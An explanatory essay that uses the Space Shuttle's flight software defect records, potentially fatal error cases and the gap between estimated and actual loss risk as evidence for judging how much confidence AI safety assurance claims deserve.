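# Failure Rates in Verified Spaceflight Software as Evidence for AI Safety Assurance

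## Verified flight software, assurance claims and priors

Flight software is the software that runs on board a spacecraft, such as a rocket, satellite, space station or rover. Space agencies check it more thoroughly than almost any other code, and after a failure they usually investigate and publish what went wrong. Their records therefore contain several decades of evidence on how much confidence careful review justifies. That evidence is now also useful for judging the safety claims of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Their systems are much harder to check than a spacecraft's code, and few of their claims have a long track record.

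Flight software is best known for steering and landing spacecraft, running their scientific instruments and communicating with Earth. *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009) describes a less visible layer underneath, which starts the computers, keeps time, processes commands, stores data and loads software corrections. This layer also includes fault protection, the code that detects and responds to trouble on board.

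Operators can reach flight software only by radio, and signal delay slows diagnosis. The software also works in real time, so a correct action that comes too late counts as a wrong one. Engineers can send new code to a spacecraft while it cruises between planets, but not during a landing. When the rover Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012, controllers on Earth learned of the touchdown 14 minutes after it happened, and the landing had lasted only minutes. Being close to Earth does not always help. The Space Shuttle could not fly during ascent or descent without active control, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), and its software often had to react in fractions of a second.

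### The usual order of checks

Engineers try to remove errors before launch because a repair after launch may come too late. They begin with the requirements, the written statements of what the software must do. NASA (2022) asks in its current software rules for requirements that are measurable, consistent with one another and individually testable. Project managers must also keep a two-way trace between each requirement, the design, the code and the tests. This trace reveals any requirement that no test covers and any code that serves no requirement.

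Next, colleagues inspect the code, often with a checklist, and NASA has them track each action they raise until someone resolves it. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, search for known kinds of error, such as using a variable that has no starting value. Dvorak reported that these tools could find problems in minutes that might take weeks to find by testing, yet they were not widely used in 2009. The 2022 rules require them.

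Testing starts with small units of code and works up to the whole program. The rules are strictest for safety-critical components, which could cause severe injury, major damage or mission failure. If such a component opens a valve only when the pressure is high and the engine is off, testers must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the valve opens. They must do this for every condition in every decision, unless a technical authority approves an exception.

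The software then has to work with real hardware. According to the National Research Council, Shuttle contractors ran the software in a dedicated laboratory to check its compatibility with the hardware interfaces, and compared the results with those of separate simulations.

Finally, in independent verification and validation, an organisation with its own management, budget and technical staff examines the software. In practice this work runs alongside the other checks. It is also easy to cut to save money. In the early 1990s the Shuttle Program Office planned to drop its independent contractor because it considered the developers' own checks mature enough. This would have saved $3.2 million a year, when the software as a whole cost well over $100 million a year. The National Research Council committee advised against the cut, partly because the code kept changing. The two latest updates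 had altered 60,000 lines in total. NASA kept the contractor, which still reported to the office in charge of the Shuttle, against the advice of earlier reviews.

### Faults, failures and residual defects

NASA distinguishes between faults and failures in software. A fault is the manifestation of an error in software that may cause a failure, and a failure is the incorrect or unwanted behaviour that follows when the system encounters the fault. For example, if a program divides by a sensor reading, the fault is present from the day the programmer writes the line, but the failure occurs only if the sensor breaks and returns zero, which may never happen. Long-hidden faults tend to be revealed in off-nominal cases, which are situations outside the planned course of the mission, such as a broken sensor.

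Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that those requirements describe what is needed in real use. If software is required to open a parachute at an altitude of 10 kilometres and does so, verification succeeds. But if the air is thinner than the designers assumed and the parachute should have opened earlier, validation has failed, and testing the software against the requirement will not reveal the problem. Most of the checks above are better suited to verification than to validation, which depends more on how well people understand the environment where the system will operate.

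Residual defects are errors that survive all the checks before release, and defect density is their number per thousand lines of code. Dvorak put the density at about one per thousand lines for a good team with a very good process, and as low as one per 10,000 for an exceptionally good process. A program of a million lines would contain 1,000 residual defects in the first case and 100 in the second. Dvorak also assumed that defects become ten times rarer with each step up in severity, so about 900 of the 1,000 would be benign, 90 of medium severity and 9 potentially fatal. These are round numbers from a thought experiment. NASA's centres did not collect software data consistently enough to test them, though the Shuttle's primary software has an unusually detailed defect record.

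### Assurance claims and learned systems

An assurance claim is a statement that a system is safe to some degree, such as "the chance of losing the vehicle on one flight is below 1 in 1,000", together with evidence for it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NASA's term "software assurance" instead refers to the activities that make sure software and the process behind it conform to requirements, standards and procedures. A team can carry out all of those activities and still make a false claim about safety, for instance because the requirements were wrong.

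A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, billions of them in the biggest systems, until the outputs are good enough by some measure. An inspector can't trace requirements to code, because the finished system contains these numbers instead of lines that correspond to requirements. The requirements are often incomplete too, since nobody has managed to write down everything that makes an answer to an open-ended question acceptable. Testers can still measure how often the system goes wrong on chosen cases, but defects per thousand lines is no longer a useful measure. Dvorak points out that flight software is deterministic, meaning that the same state always produces the same behaviour. Engineers can run many learned systems that way too, so randomness is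 not the main difference.

### From a record of failures to a prior

A prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before looking at evidence about the particular case. One way to estimate it is to count earlier cases. Suppose 200 earlier systems passed a review and 4 of them later failed badly. A new system that has passed the same review starts with a 2% chance of failing badly, and evidence about that system then changes the estimate. If it also passes a test that every sound system passes and one bad system in five passes, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

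The reference class is the set of past cases behind the count, and the choice of class can matter more than the arithmetic. Under Dvorak's two defect rates, the same million-line program has an expected 1,000 defects if its developers are classed with very good teams, or 100 if they are classed with exceptional ones, where most developers would like to think they belong.

### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

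A claim of very low risk raises a further problem, because the argument behind it may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety assessment gives only P(X|A), the risk of X given that the assessment's reasoning, A, holds, but the reader wants P(X), the risk of X allowing for the possibility that the reasoning is mistaken.

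Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1 in a million, but the argument for that figure has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.000001 × 0.99, or 0.00000099, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001. The total is 0.00001099, or about 1 in 91,000. This is about eleven times the claimed figure, and roughly nine tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. More work on the original calculation would hardly help, because the total would still be 1 in 100,000 even if the developer brought the claimed risk down to zero.

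The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A). The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests that when an argument fails, the reader should return to the prior, which is whatever it was reasonable to believe before hearing the argument. An argument with a 99% chance of being sound can therefore lower a probability by a factor of 100 at most. In the example above, it can lower a prior of 1 in 1,000 to no less than 1 in 100,000.

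Correcting a flawed argument for a risk of 1 in a billion will nearly always raise the estimate, because there is almost no room below that figure and a great deal above it. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. The person making the claim can strengthen it with a second argument that does not rest on the same assumptions, which reduces the chance that both fail together. Separate lines of evidence are therefore worth more than extra precision in one of them.

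Ord and colleagues had no direct count of how often arguments are flawed, so they used the retraction rate of scientific papers and the error rate in simple calculations as substitutes. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model put it at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They treated this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. For simple calculations, studies of hospital drug charts implied dose errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depended on the sums. Allowing for more careful workers with more time to check, they considered 1 error in 1,000 calculations a reasonable figure.

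Small error rates add up over a long argument. One analysis of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth used a chain of about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues note that an error rate of just 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the chain, far more than the risk the analysis was meant to bound. The collider had been running for five years before two other researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument.

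Biomedical papers and drug charts are a rather distant reference class for spacecraft, and an even more distant one for AI systems. The 1% in the worked example is only an illustration. Past safety claims about complicated machines would be a better guide, provided someone checked whether they held up. The same formula applies to AI, but both terms that concern a flawed argument are harder to estimate.

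### What a run of successes can show

Some safety claims rest more on a record of many runs without a failure than on argument. The rule of three limits what such a record can prove. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of more than 30 patients.

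If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, which is close to 3/n when p is small. So after 300 test landings without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The exact formula, which appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, gives 0.99%. To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in a million this way, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

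The rule also assumes that the trials resemble future use. A change to the code or a new environment may restart the count. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients, and the same holds for kinds of mission. If only 10 of the 300 landings involved a bad sensor reading, the exact bound for those landings is 26%. A long run of routine successes can therefore leave the failure rate in off-nominal cases almost unknown.

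### Defects, losses and misjudged risk

The spaceflight record includes three different measures: the number of defects left per thousand lines of code, the share of missions lost because of software, and misjudged risk, which is the gap between analysts' estimate of the chance of losing a vehicle and the actual chance.

Defect counts, mission losses and misjudged risk are not interchangeable measures. A program may contain hundreds of defects and never lose a mission, because most of them are harmless or are never triggered. A mission can also be lost even when the code meets its requirements exactly. And analysts can badly underestimate a risk that has nothing to do with software, such as a weak seal in a rocket motor. Misjudged risk is the most useful of the three for the formula above because it shows how far earlier safety estimates were from the truth.

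## The Space Shuttle's primary flight software

The Space Shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that carried NASA's astronauts on 135 flights between 1981 and 2011. When a pilot moved the hand controller, a computer read the movement and worked out what to command. Neither this system nor most others on board had a manual backup. In 1974, IBM won the contract to write the software that did this, the Primary Avionics Software System. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) puts its size at about 420,000 lines, with another 1.4 million lines of software on the ground to build and test it. About 275 people worked on it.

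During launch and re-entry, four computers ran identical copies of the program and checked their data against one another every 3 to 4 milliseconds. If one computer broke down, the other three carried on without it. This protected the crew against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the software, since all four copies would make it at the same time. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) explains that the project therefore decided in 1976 to put a separate program in a fifth computer. Another company, Rockwell, wrote this smaller backup from the same requirements. The crew could switch to it with a button but could not switch back. By 1996 no crew had needed it in flight.

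### The team and its checks

IBM kept its software testers separate from its programmers, and the two groups reported to different senior managers. In the early 1980s there were about 80 testers to 100 programmers. The managers interviewed in *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (Spector and Gifford, 1984) wanted testers to assume that nobody had tested the code before. For the first flight, about 50 testers spent two years on guidance, navigation and control alone, and built about 1,000 test cases. The managers later concluded that running tests was not the cheapest way to find errors. In departments where testers also read the code, each person found many more errors, over half of them by reading.

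NASA also trained astronauts on each release in a simulator. This was a good way to find errors, because the instructors made up combinations of failures that nobody at IBM had thought of. A new release came out about once a year. Each took up to 28 months to develop, according to the National Research Council, so several were in progress at once.

Whenever someone found an error, the team had to remove it, identify its root cause, correct the weakness in the process that had let it through, and search the rest of the program for similar errors. The last two steps matter most here because they use one error to prevent or find others. For example, after its reviewers missed three potentially fatal errors, IBM made them check explicitly for errors of those kinds.

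### What the defect density counts

Ogletree (2001), in *Space Shuttle GPCF*, reports fewer than 0.1 product defects per thousand lines of modified source code, averaged over five years. A typical release changed 2–3% of the program, or roughly 8,000 to 13,000 lines, so a rate of 0.1 per thousand comes to about one defect per release. The count excludes older errors in the code that a release left unchanged, as well as any undiscovered defects.

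James Orr, who had tested parts of the software before the Shuttle's first flight, reports in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) that more than 300 of those older errors were still in the software when Challenger launched on its last flight in January 1986. The team found them over the next 25 years. If the program was about as large in 1986 as in the 1990s, it had at least 0.7 errors per thousand lines. Applying the figure of 0.1 to the whole program would have predicted about 42 errors.

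The two densities come from different periods, and the process improved in between. But the higher density is closer to what Dvorak meant by residual defects, and it is closer to Dvorak's figure for a very good team than for an exceptional one.

The low figure also came from a process that had specialised in small changes. In 1999 NASA approved an addition to the software that managed the Shuttle's payloads, the biggest change to that software in more than a decade. More errors than expected reached the testers, and the release came out two months late.

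### Errors that could have destroyed the vehicle

NASA graded errors by their worst possible effect, regardless of its likelihood. Severity 1 meant possible loss of the Shuttle or its crew, severity 2 a threat to the mission's objectives, and severity 3 a problem that the crew could work around. An error that would occur only if two engines failed within about a second of each other therefore had the same grade as one that might occur on one flight in six. NASA put an error in a separate class, called 1N, if established procedures ruled out the situation that triggered it or if that situation was beyond the Shuttle's design limits. One mission in 1992 flew with 50 waivers for known problems in the primary software, three of them in class 1N.

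In 1991 NASA asked the National Research Council to investigate whether its process for changing the software was adequate. The council's 1993 review cited IBM's own figures, which showed that the company found about 80% of known errors before it built a release and 98% before the release first went out. Since 1981, released versions had contained 16 errors of severity 1. Eight of these were in code that flew, but no flight triggered them. Another 12 errors of lower severity did appear in flight. Three threatened the mission, and the crews worked around the other nine.

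Orr estimates that about 55 of the 2,764 errors the team found before the first flight, in April 1981, were potentially fatal. The team recorded severity only from that flight on, so Orr applied the later rate for errors in the launch and re-entry software, which was 1 in 50. Some of the 2,764 errors were in other parts of the software, which would make 55 too high, but Orr suspects that the early releases had a worse rate than 1 in 50, which would make it too low. The estimate is best taken as an order of magnitude.

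This count of 55 errors does not conflict with the National Research Council's count of 16, because the team found the 55 before the first flight. Orr counted 17 errors in software released after that flight. The team fixed seven of them before they flew, and an eighth was on board only for a launch attempt that ended on the pad. Three more flew in dormant code, and the remaining six could have harmed a crew in flight.

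Most of the difference between Orr's count of six and the Council's count of eight therefore depends on whether errors in dormant code are included. With them, Orr's count for flown software is nine, a figure the Council's review also gives in another passage. The sources also disagree about an error in the data that the primary software passed to the backup. The Council says the Shuttle flew with this error, while Orr reports that the team caught it in time. Orr describes only 15 of the 17 errors individually, so the two counts cannot be matched exactly. Both sources agree that none of the errors was triggered in flight.

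### The 1981 simulator lock-up

In September 1981 a fuel spill delayed the second Shuttle flight by about a month, and its crew went back to Houston to practise in the simulator. On 30 September they rehearsed an emergency in which all three main engines had failed and the Shuttle had to head for Rota in Spain. During the rehearsal, all four primary computers stopped responding, and a large X appeared on every display they controlled.

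The error was in a routine that connected the propellant tanks of the manoeuvring engines to the Shuttle's small steering jets. The routine did its work in several passes and stored a number to record which step came next. Orr's account of the failure runs as follows:

1. The second main engine failed, and the routine started its first steps.
2. About a second later the third engine failed. This interrupted the routine and started it again, without resetting the stored number.
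3. The number no longer matched any step. Nothing in the code checked for this, so the computer jumped into an unrelated part of the program.
4. The instructions there altered a record that the computer used to control its own operation. This set an error signal and switched on the computer's response to it, which was normally off.
5. The operating system logged the error, restored the altered record and met the same error again. It repeated this every 345 microseconds, and nothing else could run.

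All four computers had the same software and the same data, so all four failed together. The crew successfully switched to the backup after ten seconds. The error had also been present on the first flight five months earlier, though Orr puts the chance of triggering it at less than 1 in 240.

IBM's managers noticed that three or four milder errors had followed the same pattern, in which a task that took several passes was interrupted and then restarted badly. They gave the error reports to three recent graduates, who took about a week and a half to come up with seven questions to ask about any such task. One was what the code would do if the task restarted before it had finished. The managers then had a group of programmers and analysts try the questions on some modules with known errors and some without. The group found every error and raised several false alarms. When the whole organisation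 applied the questions to the whole program, it found about 35 suspected errors, 17 of them real. One was serious because it could have disabled safety checks on the booster rockets during launch, and IBM corrected it before the second flight.

But the search missed at least one error of the kind it was meant to find. In March 1986 the team found that if a second engine failed within 1.5 seconds of the start of the same propellant routine, the steering jets could fire with no propellant and be lost. Switching to the backup would not have helped. Orr believes someone examined the right variable in 1981 but explained the problem away because the requirements were confusing. By 1986 the error had been present on at least 24 flights.

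### The 1984 booster-separation error

During launch, the Shuttle had to drop its two booster rockets once they had burned out. To do this, the computers sent two commands, "arm" and then "fire", to an electronic unit called the Master Events Controller. By 1984, the many changes since the first flight had altered the program's timing. Two modules could now run in the same 40-millisecond cycle, and when they did, the interval between the two commands was upset. Orr puts the odds of this at 1 in 6.

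The team reported the problem on 23 July 1984, but people believed that the controller would work anyway. In late August, hours before the scheduled launch, a test on the real hardware showed that it would not. NASA stopped the preparations, IBM wrote a correction, and the Shuttle flew two days late. If the separation had failed in flight, the crew would have had four seconds to switch to the backup before the primary software cut power to the boosters, as its requirements specified.

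NASA was lucky as well as careful. The same mission had already tried to launch on 26 June, before anyone had reported the problem, but the launch was aborted six seconds before liftoff. If it had gone ahead, six people would have flown with a 1 in 6 chance of triggering the error. Counts of in-flight failures don't include this case.

### The 1992 Intelsat rendezvous

In May 1992 the Shuttle Endeavour went to retrieve Intelsat VI, a communications satellite stranded in too low an orbit. The crew failed to capture it on the first two approaches. On the third, the Shuttle's computers could not calculate the engine burn needed to reach the satellite, although the same calculation had succeeded 35 times earlier in the mission. The crew reloaded the software, but the calculation failed again. Mission Control calculated the burns instead, which took an extra orbit, and three astronauts caught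 the satellite by hand.

Goodman (2007), in *Lessons Learned From Seven Space Shuttle Missions*, traces the failure to a correction made three years earlier. The calculation refined an estimate repeatedly until it settled on an answer. It used a shared function that picked the middle of three numbers, one in double precision, which keeps more digits, and two in single precision. Until 1989 the function mistakenly treated all three as single precision, which hid the mismatch. Engineers noticed the mistake, checked every use of the function and corrected it to work in double precision. After that, the mix of precisions could stop the estimate from settling. Endeavour's mission was the first to attempt a rendezvous with the corrected function.

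The software failed validation but passed verification, because the code met its requirements, which specified the precision of each number. An IBM representative could therefore say that the company had coded the software properly and that it had passed all its tests before the flight.

The independent contractor, Intermetrics, came close to finding the error. After an earlier precision problem, it built a tool that found more than 3,400 places where the primary software mixed the two precisions. To save money, the program office limited the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, and nobody had classified the rendezvous calculation as safety-critical. The National Research Council committee thought that Intermetrics might well have found the error if it had been allowed to continue.

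NASA's repair added code to help the calculation settle, but in September 1993 that code made the calculation fail in a simulator, four days before another rendezvous mission. Engineers traced the failure to a rare numerical condition, and the crew flew with a procedure for working around it. Both failures began with a change meant to improve the software, though neither endangered a crew.

### Why rare scenarios hid the fatal errors

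Unlike the Intelsat and booster errors, most of the potentially fatal errors could not take effect during a fairly ordinary flight. The table gives Orr's estimates for the seven that reached the launch pad.

| Found | What had to happen | Chance of triggering | Would the backup have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1981 | The third engine fails about a second after the second | Below 1 in 240 | Yes |
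| July 1984 | Two modules run in the same cycle at booster separation | 1 in 6 | Only within four seconds |
| March 1986 | A second engine fails within 1.5 seconds of the start of the propellant routine | Below 1 in 240 | No |
| April 1986 | A crew member enters an invalid code at a critical time | About 1 in 1,000, perhaps near zero | Yes |
| July 1986 | The engines stop very early and the Shuttle changes flight mode within a narrow range of speeds | About 1 in 10,000 | Probably |
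| October 1986 | A data fault occurs while the crew is reassigning the computers' tasks | 1 in 18, given the fault | Yes |
| April 1988 | An engine fails within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition | About 1 in 100,000 | Only if the crew noticed in time |

Multiplying each error's chance of being triggered by the number of flights that carried it, then adding the results, gives a rough total of about 12% or less over the flights up to and including Challenger's last. This leaves out the booster error, which never flew, and the October 1986 error, whose odds depend on a hardware fault. It is therefore not surprising that none of the others was triggered. The booster error would have added about 17% in a single flight. A count of fatal errors is a poor measure of danger because one error that is triggered often can add more risk than several that are triggered rarely.

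Testers and crews run normal launches over and over, so errors that affect them soon show up and get fixed. Errors in untested situations stay in the code, so after years of testing most of the remaining defects are in off-nominal cases. On the Shuttle, these cases included emergencies in which a loss of control would quickly be fatal. Contingency aborts, in which more than one main engine has failed, rarely came up even in simulators.

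Tests can miss even a fairly likely error if they seldom create the conditions for it. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned first launch, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the primary ones. Programmers had earlier lengthened a delay in an apparently unrelated routine from 50 to 80 milliseconds. This created a 1 in 67 chance that the first computer to be switched on would start most of its tasks one cycle late. The error was not dangerous, and NASA launched two days later after turning the computers off and on again. Most tests began from a saved point rather than a fresh start, so they gave the error few chances to appear. Even 67 fresh starts would have missed it more than a third of the time. A laboratory spent eight hours turning computers on and off to reproduce the error, which appeared on the 75th try.

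Reading the code did not fully make up for this. The National Research Council found that inspectors explicitly considered off-nominal cases for only two narrow kinds of question. An earlier study for NASA by Herbert Hecht examined errors in two releases and concluded that a better way of handling rare conditions could prevent over half of all failures and over two thirds of the most severe. After the July 1986 error, IBM added more off-nominal tests and asked NASA to help choose them, but the possible scenarios were unlimited and the simulators were not always realistic enough. IBM could not reproduce that error in a realistic flight because the simulated Shuttle went out of control before it reached the critical point.

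The number of known errors also depends on how hard people look. In nearly five years of flying before the Challenger accident, the team found two of the seven errors in the table. NASA then stopped flying for more than two and a half years. In that time the team searched the whole program again, using what it had learned from past errors, and found the other five. According to Orr's list, all five had been on board Challenger, although the accident had nothing to do with software. After flights resumed in September 1988, the team never found another potentially fatal error that had flown. This is good evidence that the search worked, but it also shows that the short list of errors known in January 1986 was a poor guide to how many remained.

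### What 135 flights can show

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, neither because of software. By the rule of three, 135 flights without a software-caused loss put the 95% upper bound on the rate of such losses at 3/135, or about 1 in 45. The actual rate was probably much lower, but 135 flights alone are too few to show that. Near the end of the programme, NASA estimated the chance of a catastrophic software error during launch at 1 in 4,400. Supporting that figure by the same rule would have taken about 13,200 flights without such a loss.

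Even the bound of 1 in 45 is optimistic, because the software changed about once a year. Several of the potentially fatal errors were in the software for contingency aborts, which no Shuttle ever flew, so the flights give no bound on the failure rate in those emergencies.

Any greater confidence had to come from the process. According to the National Research Council's 1996 case study, demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per hour would take many years of testing, much longer than the software's lifetime. A developer must instead show statistically that consistently following a process produces software of known quality. The Shuttle team was unusually well placed to do this because it had decades of detailed error records for a single program that usually changed by only a few percent at a time.

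## The Shuttle's estimated and actual risk of loss

Software was only one of many things that could destroy a Shuttle. Analysts and managers also estimated the chance of losing a vehicle from any cause, and those estimates can be compared with the risk that crews probably faced.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of loss by listing accident scenarios and adding up their probabilities. Each scenario begins with something going wrong, such as a fuel leak, and includes the later events that make the outcome better or worse. Analysts draw these sequences as event trees, whose branches show what could happen next. They also use fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of broken parts or human errors that could cause it. The probabilities come from tests, past flights and expert judgement.

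Suppose a leak occurs on 1 flight in 200, catches fire 1 time in 10, and 1 such fire in 5 destroys the vehicle. The probability of this scenario is 1/200 × 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 10,000 per flight. The analysts do the same for every scenario on their list and add up the results.

By 2009 almost 200 people had contributed to NASA's risk assessment of the Shuttle, and outside experts had reviewed its method. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) estimates the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. The biggest contributor was a strike by a micrometeoroid or orbital debris, at 1 in 277. The assessment covered a generic mission from liftoff until the wheels stopped after landing, but excluded spacewalks, hazards from particular payloads and most work on the ground.

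Omitting a scenario from a risk assessment has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero. NASA's 1995 assessment put the risk of loss at 1 in 131 but left out micrometeoroids and orbital debris, which later became the largest item. The Shuttle programme then set a limit of 1 in 200 per mission for that hazard. The National Academies calculated that adding a risk of this size would raise the total to roughly 1 in 80.

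Interactions between parts that were never meant to affect each other are harder to list. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives both Shuttle accidents as examples. On Challenger, hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket and reached the external fuel tank. On Columbia, foam from that tank punctured the front edge of a wing, and the vehicle broke up during reentry. Tests of single subsystems tend to miss such interactions. Testing the whole vehicle in flight conditions could reveal them, but running enough tests to show that their probability was low would usually cost too much.

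NASA's analysts call the risk that an assessment omits or underestimates "unknown and underappreciated risk". Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks. Engineers knew before Challenger that the seals could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam could damage the vehicle. In a fuller version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues blame poor validation and overconfidence after earlier successes. For instance, nobody had adequately validated the models of foam damage across the full range of flight conditions.

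### Estimates made during the programme

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand. The table compares these estimates with those that Benjamin and colleagues collected.

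| Year | Who made the estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., using engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax of SERA Inc., relying more on failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1986 | NASA managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1986 | Working engineers, according to Feynman | About 1 in 100 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house assessment, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
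| 1998 | An unpublished analysis similar to the 1995 one | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | NASA's full assessments after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

At a loss rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Flight records did not support that estimate. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature solid-fuel rockets and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but the Shuttle used two on every flight, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

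Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines were just as far apart. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman tried to allow for problems that nobody had found yet. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the known problems.

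NASA officials had also treated damage on earlier flights as evidence of safety. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a booster seal to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when the cut was one radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. The erosion showed that nobody fully understood the joint, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next flight.

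### The risk in hindsight

Near the end of the programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk assessment and 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been, given the Shuttle's design at each stage. The estimated chance of losing the crew and vehicle fell from 1 in 12 on the first flight to 1 in 90 by 2011.

According to Hamlin, the Shuttle's risk of loss hardly changed over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger then cut the risk by about 40%. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam to comply with a federal directive. More debris began to hit the vehicle, and the risk rose by about 80%. The changes after Columbia reduced it by about 35%.

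Compared with 1 in 12, the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than 8,000, the engineers' by about eight and Weatherwax's by about three. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, told Florida Today in an interview reposted by collectSPACE that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. Shannon may be right about the exact figure, but Weatherwax's 1983 estimate was fairly close.

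The figure of 1 in 12 is an estimate. If every flight had carried that risk, the Shuttle would have had about a 12% chance of flying 24 times without a loss, as it did before Challenger's final flight. NASA could have been that lucky, or the true risk could have been somewhat lower.

### Taking the lessons of the accidents back out

Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a careful assessment would have found if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had not happened. They started with Hamlin's list of the main risk scenarios for the first flight. Because of the accidents, Hamlin had given high probabilities to debris strikes during launch and catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor. Benjamin and colleagues replaced these with the values NASA used near the end of the programme, about 1 in 940 for debris and 1 in 1,500 for the motors. This lowered the total estimated risk of loss for the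 first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42.

They then made the same comparison for later flights. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the actual risk was about five times the known risk, and before the 87th it was about three times. Most of the gap before the 25th flight came from the two dangers that the accidents later exposed.

The factor of five describes a hypothetical assessment that drew on 30 years of experience and lacked only the lessons of two accidents, not an estimate that NASA made in 1986. Real assessments could be much worse, as the managers' figure shows. The late values for debris and motors also reflect hardware and procedures that NASA had improved, and analysts in 1986 might have chosen different values. Both totals omit any danger that NASA never discovered, which would make the true ratio higher.

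### Other rockets and nuclear reactors

The Shuttle had only two accidents, so Benjamin and colleagues also looked at rockets that had failed more often. In a table of 19 launch systems, they show that about 28% of the systems' first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. To see how a single rocket's failure rate changed, they counted how many launches it took to reach ten failures. The American Atlas rocket had its first ten failures in 19 flights.

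For most of these rockets nobody had carried out a risk assessment, so there was no estimate to compare with the outcome. The authors inferred the known risk from the way failure rates fell over time. Benjamin and colleagues arrived at the following ratios of total to known risk at the start of each programme:

- The Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, had a ratio of about 10.
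- Atlas, developed under moderately strong time pressure, had a ratio of about 3.
- Delta had a ratio of about 1, so unknown risk added almost nothing.

Delta did better because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed on five of ten launches in its first year, and those failures had already revealed much of what would have been Delta's unknown risk.

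Nuclear power allows a comparison with a real forecast. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed assessment of this kind, predicted one core-melt accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation in the United States. By the end of 2012 there had been three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, so the rate over that earlier period was ten times the prediction.

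Benjamin and colleagues consider only Fukushima a known risk. The study had not accounted for the lack of adequate diagnostic equipment in Three Mile Island's control room, and existing assessments did not cover the kind of harmful actions that operators took at Chernobyl. If the study's figure had applied to every reactor in the world, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents by 2012. The upper end of the range is weaker evidence, because a count that stops just after an accident makes the rate look higher than it is.

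### Why unknown risk halved about every 40 flights

While unknown risk was much larger than known risk, total risk fell at a similar rate for the Shuttle, Soyuz, Atlas and Delta. Benjamin and colleagues fitted all four with curves in which the risk after n flights is the starting risk multiplied by e^(−0.018n). On these curves, risk halves every 38.5 flights and falls to about a tenth of its starting value after 125.

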